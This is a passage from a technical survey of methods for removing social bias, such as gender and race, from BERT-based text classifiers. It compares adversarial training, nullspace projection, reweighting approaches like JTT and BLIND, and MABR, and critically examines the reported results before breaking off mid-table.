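On StereoSet, where 50 is neutral, the debiased BERT scored 53.2. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to between 54.5 and 54.9, depending on the task. With ProSocialTuning, the score rose to only 53.6 for sentence similarity and 54.0 for inference. For BIOS it rose to 54.7, so the penalty made almost no difference to the StereoSet score there. BERT's actual bias on BIOS fell much further, from 0.013 to 0.003, which again shows that stereotype test scores are only loosely related to a classifier's behaviour.

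Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forgetting causes the relearning. But a penalty on changing the weights limits new learning as well as forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show which one causes the relearning.

### Freezing the debiased parts

A stricter remedy is to freeze the whole encoder after the first stage, so that the debiased weights cannot change. When Jin and colleagues tried this, the results were mostly worse. Accuracy on the second set of abusive tweets fell from 91.2% to 83.3%, and the share of tweets in African-American English that the classifier correctly passed fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. They suggest that a frozen encoder leaves the classifier too little flexibility, so it relies on simple shortcuts. Penalising all changes to the encoder, a milder remedy, did not help overall either.

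In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) add a small part to BERT and train only that part on text with gendered or racial words swapped. They then freeze only that part and fine-tune the rest of BERT on the task. They tried four types: adapters, prompt tuning (trainable vectors added to the input), LoRA (small corrections to the weight matrices) and sparse fine-tuning (changes to a small selection of weights).

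| Where the debiasing is stored | StereoSet score before fine-tuning (50 is neutral) | Accuracy on BIOS | TPR gap on BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary BERT) | 60.03 | 81.29% | 13.05 |
| Whole model, not frozen | 60.28 | 81.27% | 12.86 |
| Adapter | 57.10 | 81.28% | 13.22 |
| Prompt tuning | 56.64 | 81.10% | 11.98 |
| LoRA | 58.85 | 81.28% | 13.67 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 57.90 | 81.34% | 12.04 |

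Prompt tuning and sparse fine-tuning each reduced the TPR gap by about one point with almost no loss of accuracy. Adapters and LoRA slightly widened the gap, even though both had improved the StereoSet score. Debiasing the whole model and then fine-tuning it normally made almost no difference, much as one would expect from Steed and colleagues' work.

The results for race were better on Gab posts, where all four types brought false alarms for racial group words closer to the overall rate. Prompt tuning roughly halved the difference, from 1.01 to 0.54. On artificial sentences, the difference was only 0.01 for ordinary BERT, but it rose to 0.12 with LoRA and 0.25 with sparse fine-tuning.

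Freezing the added part keeps its weights from being overwritten, but the rest of BERT can still change. If a shortcut works on the task data, the trainable weights can learn it and cancel the frozen part's effect. This may be why the gains on BIOS are so small.

### The BERT-NLI experiment

Masoudian and colleagues used a small experiment to argue that developers need to debias during fine-tuning even if they start from a debiased model. They compared BERT-Base with BERT-NLI, which they describe as a gender-debiased version. They trained adapters in both and used probes to measure how much gender information the embeddings contained.

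On BIOS, leakage was 67.0% for BERT-Base and 64.5% for BERT-NLI, the supposedly debiased model. On PAN16, BERT-NLI leaked more than BERT-Base (73.7% against 70.7%) and was less accurate on the task (88.2% against 92.4%). The two models had nearly equal leakage for dialect on FDCL18 (93.3% and 93.5%) and for age on PAN16 (42.4% and 42.5%).

The researchers take this as a reason for their method, which pulls the embeddings of each class together during fine-tuning. But they probed the models only after training the adapters, so they don't know how much gender information either model contained beforehand. BERT-NLI may have started with as much as BERT-Base, in which case fine-tuning did not reintroduce any. They also kept the encoder's own weights fixed while training the adapters, so training could not have overwritten any earlier debiasing.

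Another problem with the starting point is that the paper Masoudian and colleagues cite for BERT-NLI, *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022), deals with a different kind of bias. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often guess the answer from superficial clues, such as words that are common in contradictions. Wu and colleagues generated new training examples and filtered out those that strengthened such clues. The clues they list are single words and word pairs, the length of the second sentence, the overlap between the two sentences, and anything that lets a model answer from the second sentence alone.

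That list does not include gender. The filter could catch a gendered word that happened to go with one of the three answers, but Wu and colleagues were trying to improve models' inference, and they tested for that. Unless Masoudian and colleagues used a different model from the one they cite, BERT-NLI had probably never been debiased for gender. The two encoders have nearly equal scores for dialect and age, and their gender scores differ in opposite directions on the two datasets, which is about what one would expect if the only difference between them were that one had been trained on inference.

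## How do methods use protected-attribute labels when they have them?

Fine-tuning can restore a shortcut that earlier debiasing removed, so most label-dependent methods work during fine-tuning or just after it. These methods, which label-free ones have to match, differ mainly in how they use the label. Some train a second classifier to predict it, some use it to sort embeddings into groups, and others use it to weight the training examples. None of them needs the label once the classifier is in use.

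### Training the encoder against an adversary

Adversarial removal adds a second classifier, called the adversary, which predicts the protected attribute from the embedding. Training improves the adversary's predictions and at the same time changes the encoder so that those predictions fail. If $e = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$ is the embedding, $h$ the classification layer, $a$ the adversary, $y$ the right answer for the task and $z$ the protected-attribute label, the two goals are

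$$\min_{\mathrm{Enc},\,h} \; L(h(e), y) - \lambda L(a(e), z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{a} \; L(a(e), z).$$

$L$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight removing the attribute gets. Elazar and Goldberg pursue both goals in a single pass with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the embedding forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. For a nurse's biography labelled "woman", one training step goes like this:

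1. The encoder computes the embedding. The classification layer predicts an occupation from it, and the adversary gives "woman" a probability of 80%.
2. The training program compares the first prediction with "nurse" and the second with the gender label. The label enters only here.
3. The adversary's weights change in the ordinary direction, so that it would give "woman" a higher probability next time.
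4. The adversary's gradient continues back towards the encoder. Suppose the adversary is a single layer that gives the first number in the embedding a weight of 2. The gradient for that number is $(0.8 - 1) \times 2 = -0.4$, so raising the number would help the adversary. With $\lambda = 1$, the reversal layer turns this into $+0.4$, and the update lowers the number instead.
5. The encoder's weights change according to the sum of this reversed gradient and the ordinary gradient from the occupation loss.

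Masoudian and colleagues use two versions of adversarial training as baselines. In FTADV the reversed gradient updates the whole encoder, and in ADPADV it updates only an adapter.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained a recurrent encoder this way, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. But a probe trained afterwards, which they call the attacker, still predicted the attribute better than chance, even with the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

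| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 |

Attackers also succeeded on the data used for adversarial training, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting does not explain the gap between adversary and attacker. A likelier reason is that the encoder is trained against only the current adversary at each step, and can lower that adversary's accuracy by encoding the information in a form it does not yet detect. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, whose vectors may have had too few updates to lose their association with one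 group.

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, relate the adversary's loss to mutual information, which measures how much the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute:

$$I(e; z) \geq H(z) - \text{adversary's loss}.$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the embedding, which is one bit for two groups of equal size. An adversary that always outputs 50% has a loss of one bit, so the right-hand side is zero. The inequality then shows only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true. Adversarial removal therefore reduces a lower bound on the mutual information, which can itself stay well above that bound.

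The same loss makes training unstable. It has no maximum, so the encoder can keep increasing it by making the adversary more confidently wrong, at the expense of the task. With $\lambda = 5$, Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier never got above 50%. Training against five adversaries at once brought the attacker down to 54.8%, but with ten the classifier could not learn the task. Orgad and Belinkov tried adversarial training in their own setting, found it "highly unstable and impractical", and left it out of their comparison. Masoudian and colleagues, however, got usable classifiers from both of their adversarial baselines with $\lambda$ fixed at 1.

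### Making the groups' embeddings overlap

Masoudian and colleagues call their third label-dependent baseline ADPMMD. They describe it as mutual information reduction and cite Colombo and colleagues for it, but the name points to a different quantity. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. Hauzenberger and colleagues, who share three authors with the Masoudian paper, write out the loss:

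$$L_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} \phi(e_i) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j \in B} \phi(e_j) \right\rVert^2.$$

The protected-attribute label splits the examples into groups $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members. The function $\phi$ maps each embedding into a larger space, and the loss is the squared distance between the two groups' average mapped embeddings. Adding this loss to the task loss trains the encoder to make the groups' embeddings overlap, without using an adversary.

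The mapping $\phi$ matters because two groups can have the same average embedding and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with two women at −1 and 1 and two men both at 0. Both groups average 0, so a loss that compared plain averages would be zero. Hauzenberger and colleagues build $\phi$ from Gaussian kernels, which score how close two points are. With one kernel of width 1, the loss in this example is about 0.35, so training would still pull the groups together.

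Colombo and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on mutual information and train the encoder to lower an estimate of that bound, which should also lower the mutual information. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions, in which case mutual information is also zero. When they are above zero, the two measures can rank two models differently by how much information they contain. ADPMMD's results, which come from distribution matching, therefore don't show how well Colombo and colleagues' estimator would have done.

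### Projecting the attribute out after training

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) edits the embeddings after standard fine-tuning. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the protected-attribute labels from the frozen embeddings, then remove the direction it uses. They repeat this with a new classifier each time until no linear classifier does better than guessing, then retrain only the final classification layer on the projected embeddings.

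Each round works like SentDebias at its standard strength, but takes the direction from the classifier's weights $w$. It subtracts $\frac{w \cdot e}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$ from each embedding $e$.

Suppose each embedding $e$ has two numbers, the average is (2, 1) for women and (1, −2) for men, and the classifier has weights $w = (3, 4)$. For the women's average, $w \cdot e = 10$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 25$, so the projection subtracts 10/25 = 0.4 times $w$ and gives (0.8, −0.6). For the men's average, $w \cdot e = -5$, and the result is (1.6, −1.2). The classifier's score is now zero for both averages, so it no longer separates them. But they are still one unit apart along the line perpendicular to $w$, and a new classifier could use that difference.

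This is why INLP needs many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 for BERT, each removing one of the 768 dimensions. In each round, they trained the classifier on data about people from one randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable across the whole dataset but detectable among nurses.

One projection can be enough if the direction is better chosen. The difference between the two averages above is (1, 3), and projecting out that direction sends both averages to (1.5, −0.5). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests this method on word vectors and finds that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

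RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), searches for the best direction directly. It sets up a minimax game, in which a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ tries to recover the attribute while a projection $P$ tries to prevent it. In the notation of *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), adapted slightly, the game is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_{n} \ell(z_n, \theta^{\top} P e_n).$$

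The loss $\ell$ compares the prediction with the label $z_n$. The method resembles adversarial removal, but the encoder stays frozen and $P$ may remove only a fixed number of dimensions. Removing one dimension was enough to eliminate the gender information that linear classifiers can detect.

### Why non-linear information survives

Projection prevents only linear classifiers from recovering a protected attribute. For example, suppose the women's representations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn that rule.

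Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same effect in word vectors. After INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this with IGBP, which trains a neural network to predict the attribute and uses its gradients to move each embedding to the network's decision boundary.

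Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a linear classification layer can't use gender if gender is linearly protected, but this does not hold in general when there are many classes. In the four-point example, a linear layer with four occupations could assign a different one to each corner, and the predicted occupation would then reveal the person's gender exactly. BIOS has 28 occupations, so this problem could matter there.

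Results for INLP on BIOS vary widely. Ravfogel and colleagues report that it roughly halved the TPR gap for BERT, from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Orgad and Belinkov measured almost no change in the gap, from 0.136 to 0.131. This may be because they fine-tuned BERT before applying INLP, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used the pretrained embeddings without fine-tuning. Orgad and Belinkov attribute the difference to their balanced test set, but this is less likely because the true positive rate is calculated separately for the men and women in each occupation, so discarding some of the men should not change it on average.

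Projection also reduces accuracy more when the attribute and the task are closely linked. On tweets where one group wrote 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, INLP cut the TPR gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With balanced data, accuracy fell by only one point, and the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.16.

### Changing how much each example counts

Reweighting methods don't try to remove anything from the embedding. They change which examples have the most influence on training.

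FairBatch, by Yuji Roh and colleagues, uses the labels to adjust how many examples from each group go into each batch, the small set of examples used for one update, as training proceeds. If the classifier misses more positive tweets in African-American English than in standard English, later batches can contain more positive tweets in African-American English. FairBatch needs the labels both to measure this difference and to fill the batches. It has versions for equal opportunity, equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates) and demographic parity, but the choice made little difference when Orgad and Belinkov tested them. They used FairBatch for sentiment but not for BIOS, because it handles only tasks with two classes. On BERT, it reduced the TPR gap from 0.267 to 0.210, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%.

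Orgad and Belinkov's label-dependent method trains a demographics detector alongside the main classifier. The detector is a single linear layer that predicts gender or race from the embedding. When it gives the correct group a high probability, a formula called debiased focal loss reduces the example's weight in the main loss. A biography that mentions a husband and a women's college would thus have less influence on training than one with few signs of gender. The method uses the protected-attribute label both to train the detector and to check how much probability it gave the correct group.

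The detector resembles an adversary, except that its gradient never reaches the encoder. The encoder is trained only on the reweighted task loss, which avoids the competition between encoder and adversary that makes adversarial training unstable. On sentiment, the TPR gap fell to 0.124 with accuracy at 76.2%, a better result than FairBatch, INLP or RLACE with BERT. On BIOS, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.122, and accuracy dropped by three points. The correlation between the gaps and the gender make-up of each occupation fell further, from 0.81 to 0.60.

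### A recent example: FairNVT

Newer methods tend to combine several of these ideas. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, designed theirs mainly for images but also tested it on BIOS with a frozen BERT. It has two adapters, one for the task and one for the protected attribute, and it uses the label in three places:

- The attribute adapter learns to predict gender, so that gender information collects in its embedding. FairNVT limits the length of that embedding, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the task embedding before the final classifier.
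- A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the task embedding and the gender labels. A related penalty, which needs no labels, discourages the two embeddings from pointing in similar directions.
- A fairness loss penalises differences in the average predictions for men and women. If the average probability of "nurse" is 8% for women and 2% for men, that occupation adds 0.06.

On BIOS, FairNVT reached 80.6% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 1.6 points, compared with 72.8% and 2.0 points for ordinary BERT. INLP's gap was 1.7 points, and FairNVT's lead over it is no larger than the variation between runs. ConGater was more accurate, at 82.4%, with a gap of 1.9 points. The ordinary BERT looks poorly trained, since other studies got between 81% and 86% accuracy from it. Tang and colleagues report only demographic parity for BIOS, not TPR gaps, and even a perfect classifier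 would violate demographic parity on this dataset.

The tests on photographs cast doubt on whether the noise removes gender information. When the task was to recognise smiling, an attacker identified gender 68.3% of the time from the task embedding, but only 52.1% of the time from the combined embedding. The combined embedding contains the whole task embedding, so an attacker that ignored the noisy half would score 68.3% again. The noise therefore lowered this attacker's accuracy without removing the information. The fairness loss seems to account for most of the reduction in bias in the predictions. On its own, it brought the demographic parity gap on this task down to 8.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full method and 14.1 without the fairness loss, the penalties or the noise.

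### What the labels cost

Each additional attribute usually needs its own adversary, projection or detector. Hauzenberger and colleagues reduce the storage required by training an ordinary classifier, then learning a small set of changes to its weights for each attribute. When the model is in use, a developer can apply the changes for gender, age or both, or leave out the gender changes for a text about pregnancy, where gender may be relevant. Three attributes then require three sets of changes instead of seven debiased models, one for each combination of attributes. Each set has at most 1% as many weights as BERT-Base, and some for gender have only 0.01%.

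The projection methods do not work well when only a small sample is labelled. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2024) tested INLP, RLACE and IGBP with varying numbers of labelled examples. With up to 100 labels for sentiment or 1,000 for occupations, all three left larger TPR gaps than the paper's own label-free method. They did better with 1,000 labels for sentiment and 100,000 for occupations, which is about a quarter of the biographies in BIOS.

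Iskander and colleagues suggest that a few examples aren't enough to locate the attribute among so many dimensions. Geometry supports this, because a linear classifier can almost always perfectly separate 100 embeddings of 768 numbers each into any two groups, even if the labels are random. The direction it finds may therefore have little to do with gender, and projecting it out would leave most of the gender information in place.

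## Can bias be found from which examples are easy for the model?

A developer without protected-attribute labels can still see which training examples the model gets right. Three methods use this record to look for bias. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. BLIND trains a small classifier, the success detector, to predict from the embedding whether the model will be right, and reduces the weight of examples where that prediction is accurate. MABR puts a detector on every layer of the encoder, then trains the encoder so that its embeddings don't show which examples the detectors picked out.

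### What errors can reveal

All three methods assume that a shortcut affects which examples the model gets right and wrong. For example, if a classifier uses gender to tell nurses from surgeons, female surgeons and male nurses should be overrepresented among its errors.

The surgeons in BIOS show how weak this signal can be. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-counting classifier would miss about 66 women and 248 men. Women are overrepresented among the errors, making up 21% of them compared with 14.6% of the group, but four out of five missed surgeons are men. Counting every missed surgeon five times would raise women's share of the total weight only to about 18%.

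### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, designed JTT for any shortcut, social or not. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.

The second model minimises

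$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} L(x,y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} L(x,y),$$

where $L(x,y)$ is the usual loss on text $x$ with right answer $y$. The first model has to stop early because a large network can eventually fit almost all of its training data, which would leave the error set empty.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on two image and two text datasets. They then used group labels to check whether the error set contained the group on which an ordinary model does worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

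| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Share of the group that the error set captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | Land or water in the background | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA (photographs) | Gender, when predicting hair colour | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Mention of a social group | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |
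| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Negation words | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |

The worst group is 2 to 16 times as common in the error set as in the training data. But at least four-fifths of each error set comes from other groups, and the signal is weakest for MultiNLI.

On the online comments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. Balancing the numbers of toxic and harmless comments worked about as well, so JTT's gain may not have depended on finding the neglected groups. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, and average accuracy fell by almost four points.

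Two further experiments on the bird photographs show where JTT's benefit comes from. When the researchers replaced each example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%, so JTT evidently works by changing the balance between groups, and the choice of examples within each group matters little. When they removed waterbirds on water from the error set, accuracy fell to 80.7%, even though the shortcut gives the right answer for those birds. The first model often misclassifies them because waterbirds are uncommon in the training data, so part of JTT's benefit comes from giving more weight to a rare class. The occupations in BIOS also differ greatly in size, so an error set there could easily consist mostly of people in the small occupations, whatever their gender.

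Keeping the error set fixed also helped. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the researchers recomputed the set every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10. They did not know why more frequent updates lowered accuracy. BLIND and MABR reselect examples throughout training, so they may have the same problem.

When Orgad and Belinkov applied JTT to BERT, the TPR gap on Twitter sentiment fell from 0.267 to 0.194, with accuracy about one point lower. On BIOS the gap stayed at 0.136 and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.6%. One likely reason JTT reduced the gap only on the sentiment data is that they had skewed that data so that one group wrote 70% of the positive tweets and the other 70% of the negative ones. Errors from using the group to predict sentiment would then be common. JTT isn't entirely label-free, because choosing its settings requires group labels on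 a validation set.

### Easy for a good reason, hard for a bad one

An example can be easy to classify because it contains legitimate evidence, such as the mention of a nursing licence in a biography. BLIND and MABR still treat easy examples as suspect. To justify this, both papers cite *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021), which argues that in complex language tasks, every simple correlation between a single feature and the answer is spurious. For example, "amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

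Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance* to show why correlation with the label is not enough to identify a harmful feature. A word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the right answer, and it can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing it would. He concludes that almost every feature correlates with the label to some extent, so finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject. A success detector doesn't use such knowledge, so it would treat "nursing" and "she" alike if both made nurses easy to recognise.

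Examples can also be hard because their labels are wrong. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for such examples in JTT's error sets. One was a claim that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968, which the dataset labelled as supported even though the accompanying evidence gave the year as 1998. BERT correctly predicted that the evidence refuted the claim, so JTT would count this prediction as an error and give the mislabelled example more weight when training the second model.

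Chen and colleagues searched for examples whose embeddings lay unusually far from the centre of their class. In a fact-checking dataset, they found labelling mistakes in 24 of 100 such outliers and in 1 of 100 other training examples. On MultiNLI the figures were 10 and 4. Removing outliers from the error set before retraining raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3%. On the fact-checking data, it barely changed worst-group accuracy but raised average accuracy by 0.6 points. Most of the labelling mistakes are probably in a minority of the error set, so they make JTT less effective but don't stop it from working.

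Another method, Learning from Failure, can break down. It trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and continually reweights the training examples to favour those that are hard for the biased model. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) tests it on pictures of handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour, with random labels on 1% of the pictures. Training collapsed after a few iterations and didn't recover. The colour always matched the true digit, so only pictures with wrong labels contradicted the shortcut of predicting the label from the colour.

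Twitter sentiment and BIOS may also contain wrong labels, since people sometimes use emojis sarcastically and an automatic search can misread a job title.

### BLIND's success detector

BLIND trains the success detector and the main classifier together. The detector is a single linear layer that reads the embedding. It sees neither the right answer for the task nor any protected attribute, and learns only from whether the main classifier was right. It feeds into debiased focal loss, the same formula that Orgad and Belinkov use with their demographics detector:

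$$L_{\mathrm{BLIND}} = (1-p)^{\gamma} \, L_{\mathrm{task}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the detector gave to the actual outcome, which is success if the classifier was right and failure if it was wrong. $\gamma$ controls the strength, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning.

Suppose $\gamma = 2$ and the classifier gets two biographies right. The detector gave the classifier a 90% probability of getting the first one right, so that biography's loss is multiplied by $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$. It gave a 50% probability for the second, so the multiplier is $(1-0.5)^2 = 0.25$, which is 25 times as large.

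The ratio between these two weights is $5^{\gamma}$, which grows from 5 at $\gamma = 1$ to 625 at $\gamma = 4$. To make training more stable, researchers often divide the detector's scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would lower the 90% probability to 75% and raise its multiplier from 0.01 to about 0.06.

As with the demographics detector, the success detector's gradient stops before it reaches the encoder. Otherwise, training would change the embeddings to make success easier to predict, which could strengthen the features that BLIND is meant to weaken. Each update must also treat the multiplier as a constant. If the gradient passed through it, training could lower the loss simply by raising $p$.

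### How much does the detector know?

With BERT, the success detector was right 85% of the time on occupations and 76% on sentiment. Orgad and Belinkov call this accuracy non-trivial and say the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities closely match how often the classifier succeeds.

However, the BLIND-trained classifiers were right 82.6% of the time on occupations and 76.1% of the time on sentiment. If these figures come from similar data, a detector that always predicted success would be almost as accurate as the real one. A detector that gave the classifier's overall accuracy as the probability of success for every example would also be perfectly calibrated.

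Balanced accuracy is more informative. On occupations, the detector correctly identified 95% of the classifier's successes but only 33% of its errors, for a balanced accuracy of 64%. On sentiment, it identified 94% of successes and 22% of errors, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Both scores are above chance, so the detector had learned a little about which examples the classifier gets wrong.

The detector would change the training even if it had learned nothing from the text. If it predicts success with 80% probability every time and $\gamma = 2$, the multiplier is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ when the classifier is right and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ when it is wrong, so each error counts 16 times as much as each success. BLIND would then act much like JTT with an error set that changes at every step, and this effect would not depend on BLIND's premise that the embedding reveals which examples contain a shortcut.

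As a control, Orgad and Belinkov trained the detector on random labels. But if the random labels are evenly split, that detector will give probabilities near 50%, and all examples will have nearly equal weight. The control can rule out side effects of the extra machinery, but it can't show whether any benefit comes from what the detector learned from the embeddings or simply from giving errors more weight. A detector that always predicts 80% would have been a better control.

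### Which examples BLIND penalises

Orgad and Belinkov count an example as penalised if the detector gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. They compared the success detector with a demographics detector trained on the same embeddings. The last column below shows how often both would penalise the same example if they did so independently, which is the product of their separate rates.

| Task and outcome | Success detector penalises | Demographics detector penalises | Both penalise | Expected if unrelated |
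|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, classifier right | 95% | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| Occupation, classifier wrong | 33% | 98% | 32% | 32% |
| Sentiment, classifier right | 94% | 73% | 69% | 69% |
| Sentiment, classifier wrong | 22% | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The success detector penalises nearly all examples that the classifier gets right and a minority of those it gets wrong. The researchers argue that this prevents the classifier from overfitting to easy examples, which may contain more bias. The detectors overlap heavily on correctly classified examples, and the researchers suggest that this overlap matters for debiasing.

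But two unrelated detectors that each penalise most examples would overlap exactly this much. With DeBERTa, another encoder, the overlap is within about one percentage point of what unrelated detectors would produce. Once we know whether the classifier was right, knowing that the success detector penalised an example doesn't help us predict whether the demographics detector could identify the person's gender or race. The detectors' exact probabilities might still be related, since the 50% cut-off treats 60% and 99% the same. But this comparison gives no sign that the success detector finds examples with demographic information.

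Penalising only the examples that the classifier gets right, and not its predictable errors, worked less well. The researchers also suggest that a detector better at predicting errors might improve BLIND. The demographics detector penalises 70% of the errors on sentiment and 98% on occupations, so the two methods differ most in how they treat errors.

### BLIND's effect on embeddings and predictions

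Orgad and Belinkov measured how much demographic information remained in BERT's embeddings by training probes on them and calculating how much the embeddings help to compress the list of gender or race labels. Greater compression means the information is easier to extract. The information tended to become harder to extract as $\gamma$ rose, even though BLIND never used those labels. But accuracy also tended to fall, and training collapsed at extreme settings. Some of the change may therefore come from the embeddings losing useful information of every kind.

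The effect on predictions was smaller. On Twitter sentiment with BERT, the TPR gap fell from 0.267 to 0.240, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for the random-label control. In the more detailed set, the control's gap was 0.253, so about half the improvement occurred without a working detector. With DeBERTa, BLIND and the control both had a gap of 0.243, compared with 0.270 for ordinary fine-tuning. BLIND did slightly better than the control on independence, which measures whether predictions differ between groups.

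On BIOS, BERT's gap didn't shrink (0.137 against 0.136), and accuracy fell by almost four points. Other measures improved. The correlation between the gaps and the gender make-up of each occupation fell from 0.81 to 0.69, and the sufficiency score fell from 1.559 to 1.097, with no such drop in the control. BLIND seems to have made the errors follow occupational stereotypes less closely without reducing the overall gap. DeBERTa's gap fell from 0.134 to 0.123, but it also fell to 0.129 in the control.

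Iskander and colleagues, whose group includes Belinkov, later reran both JTT and BLIND with BERT. On BIOS, BLIND reduced the gap from 14.7 to 13.8 points, and JTT reduced it to 14.2. On sentiment, BLIND reduced it from 25.3 to 22.7, and JTT reduced it to 23.7. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers suggest that both methods have a limited effect because they weight examples by difficulty rather than addressing social bias directly.

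Tests by other groups are less direct. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, applied BLIND to recognising emotions in speech and got almost the same results as with ordinary training. The TPR gap went from 0.19 to 0.20 in one dataset and from 0.28 to 0.24 in another. But they kept the speech encoder frozen, so BLIND could change only the layers that classify its output. They also set $\gamma$ to 0.7, lower than any value that Orgad and Belinkov tried. At that setting, an undecided example counts only about three times as much as one with $p = 0.9$.

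Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, fine-tuned BERT on general language tasks and measured how strongly its embeddings associated men with mathematics and women with the arts. With BLIND, the average score fell from 0.244 to 0.073, but the score on film reviews rose from 0.149 to 0.238. This is weak evidence either way because they ran each test once and averaged positive and negative scores, which can cancel out.

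### How MABR works

Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR* (Multilayer Adversarial Bias Removal), start with BLIND's success detector but use its output differently. They expect the encoder's lower layers to contain biases attached to single words and its higher layers to contain subtler ones, such as an association between leadership and men, so they give each layer its own detector.

1. For one pass through the data, train the main classifier normally. Train the detector at each layer to predict whether the classifier will be right.
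2. For each later batch, run the classifier and all the detectors again.
3. At each layer, flag an example as biased if that layer's detector gives a score above a threshold $\tau$.
4. Also flag every example that the classifier gets wrong, as a "hard" biased example.
5. At each layer, train a second small classifier, the discriminator, to tell flagged examples from unflagged ones.
6. Reverse the discriminators' gradients before they reach the encoder, so that the encoder learns to make the two kinds of example look alike. The detectors keep training, but their own gradients don't reach the encoder.

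The encoder's weights $\theta$ change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{main}}}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{l} \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,l}}{\partial \theta} \right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_{\mathrm{main}}$ the task loss and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,l}$ the discriminator's loss at layer $l$. The minus sign in front of the sum is the gradient reversal. It works as in adversarial removal, except that a flag produced during training replaces the gender or race label.

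Step 4 is meant to correct a weakness in step 3, where the detectors mostly pick out simple examples with obvious clues. But it also means that "biased" covers two opposite kinds of example, confident successes and errors. An example goes unflagged only if the classifier gets it right and the detector doesn't give it a high score. A female nurse whom the classifier easily recognises and a female surgeon whom it misclassifies would both be flagged.

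The three methods can therefore treat the same example very differently. The table uses $\lambda = 5$ for JTT, $\gamma = 2$ for BLIND and a threshold of 0.8 for MABR.

| Outcome | Detector's predicted chance of success | Weight in JTT | Weight in BLIND | Flag in MABR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
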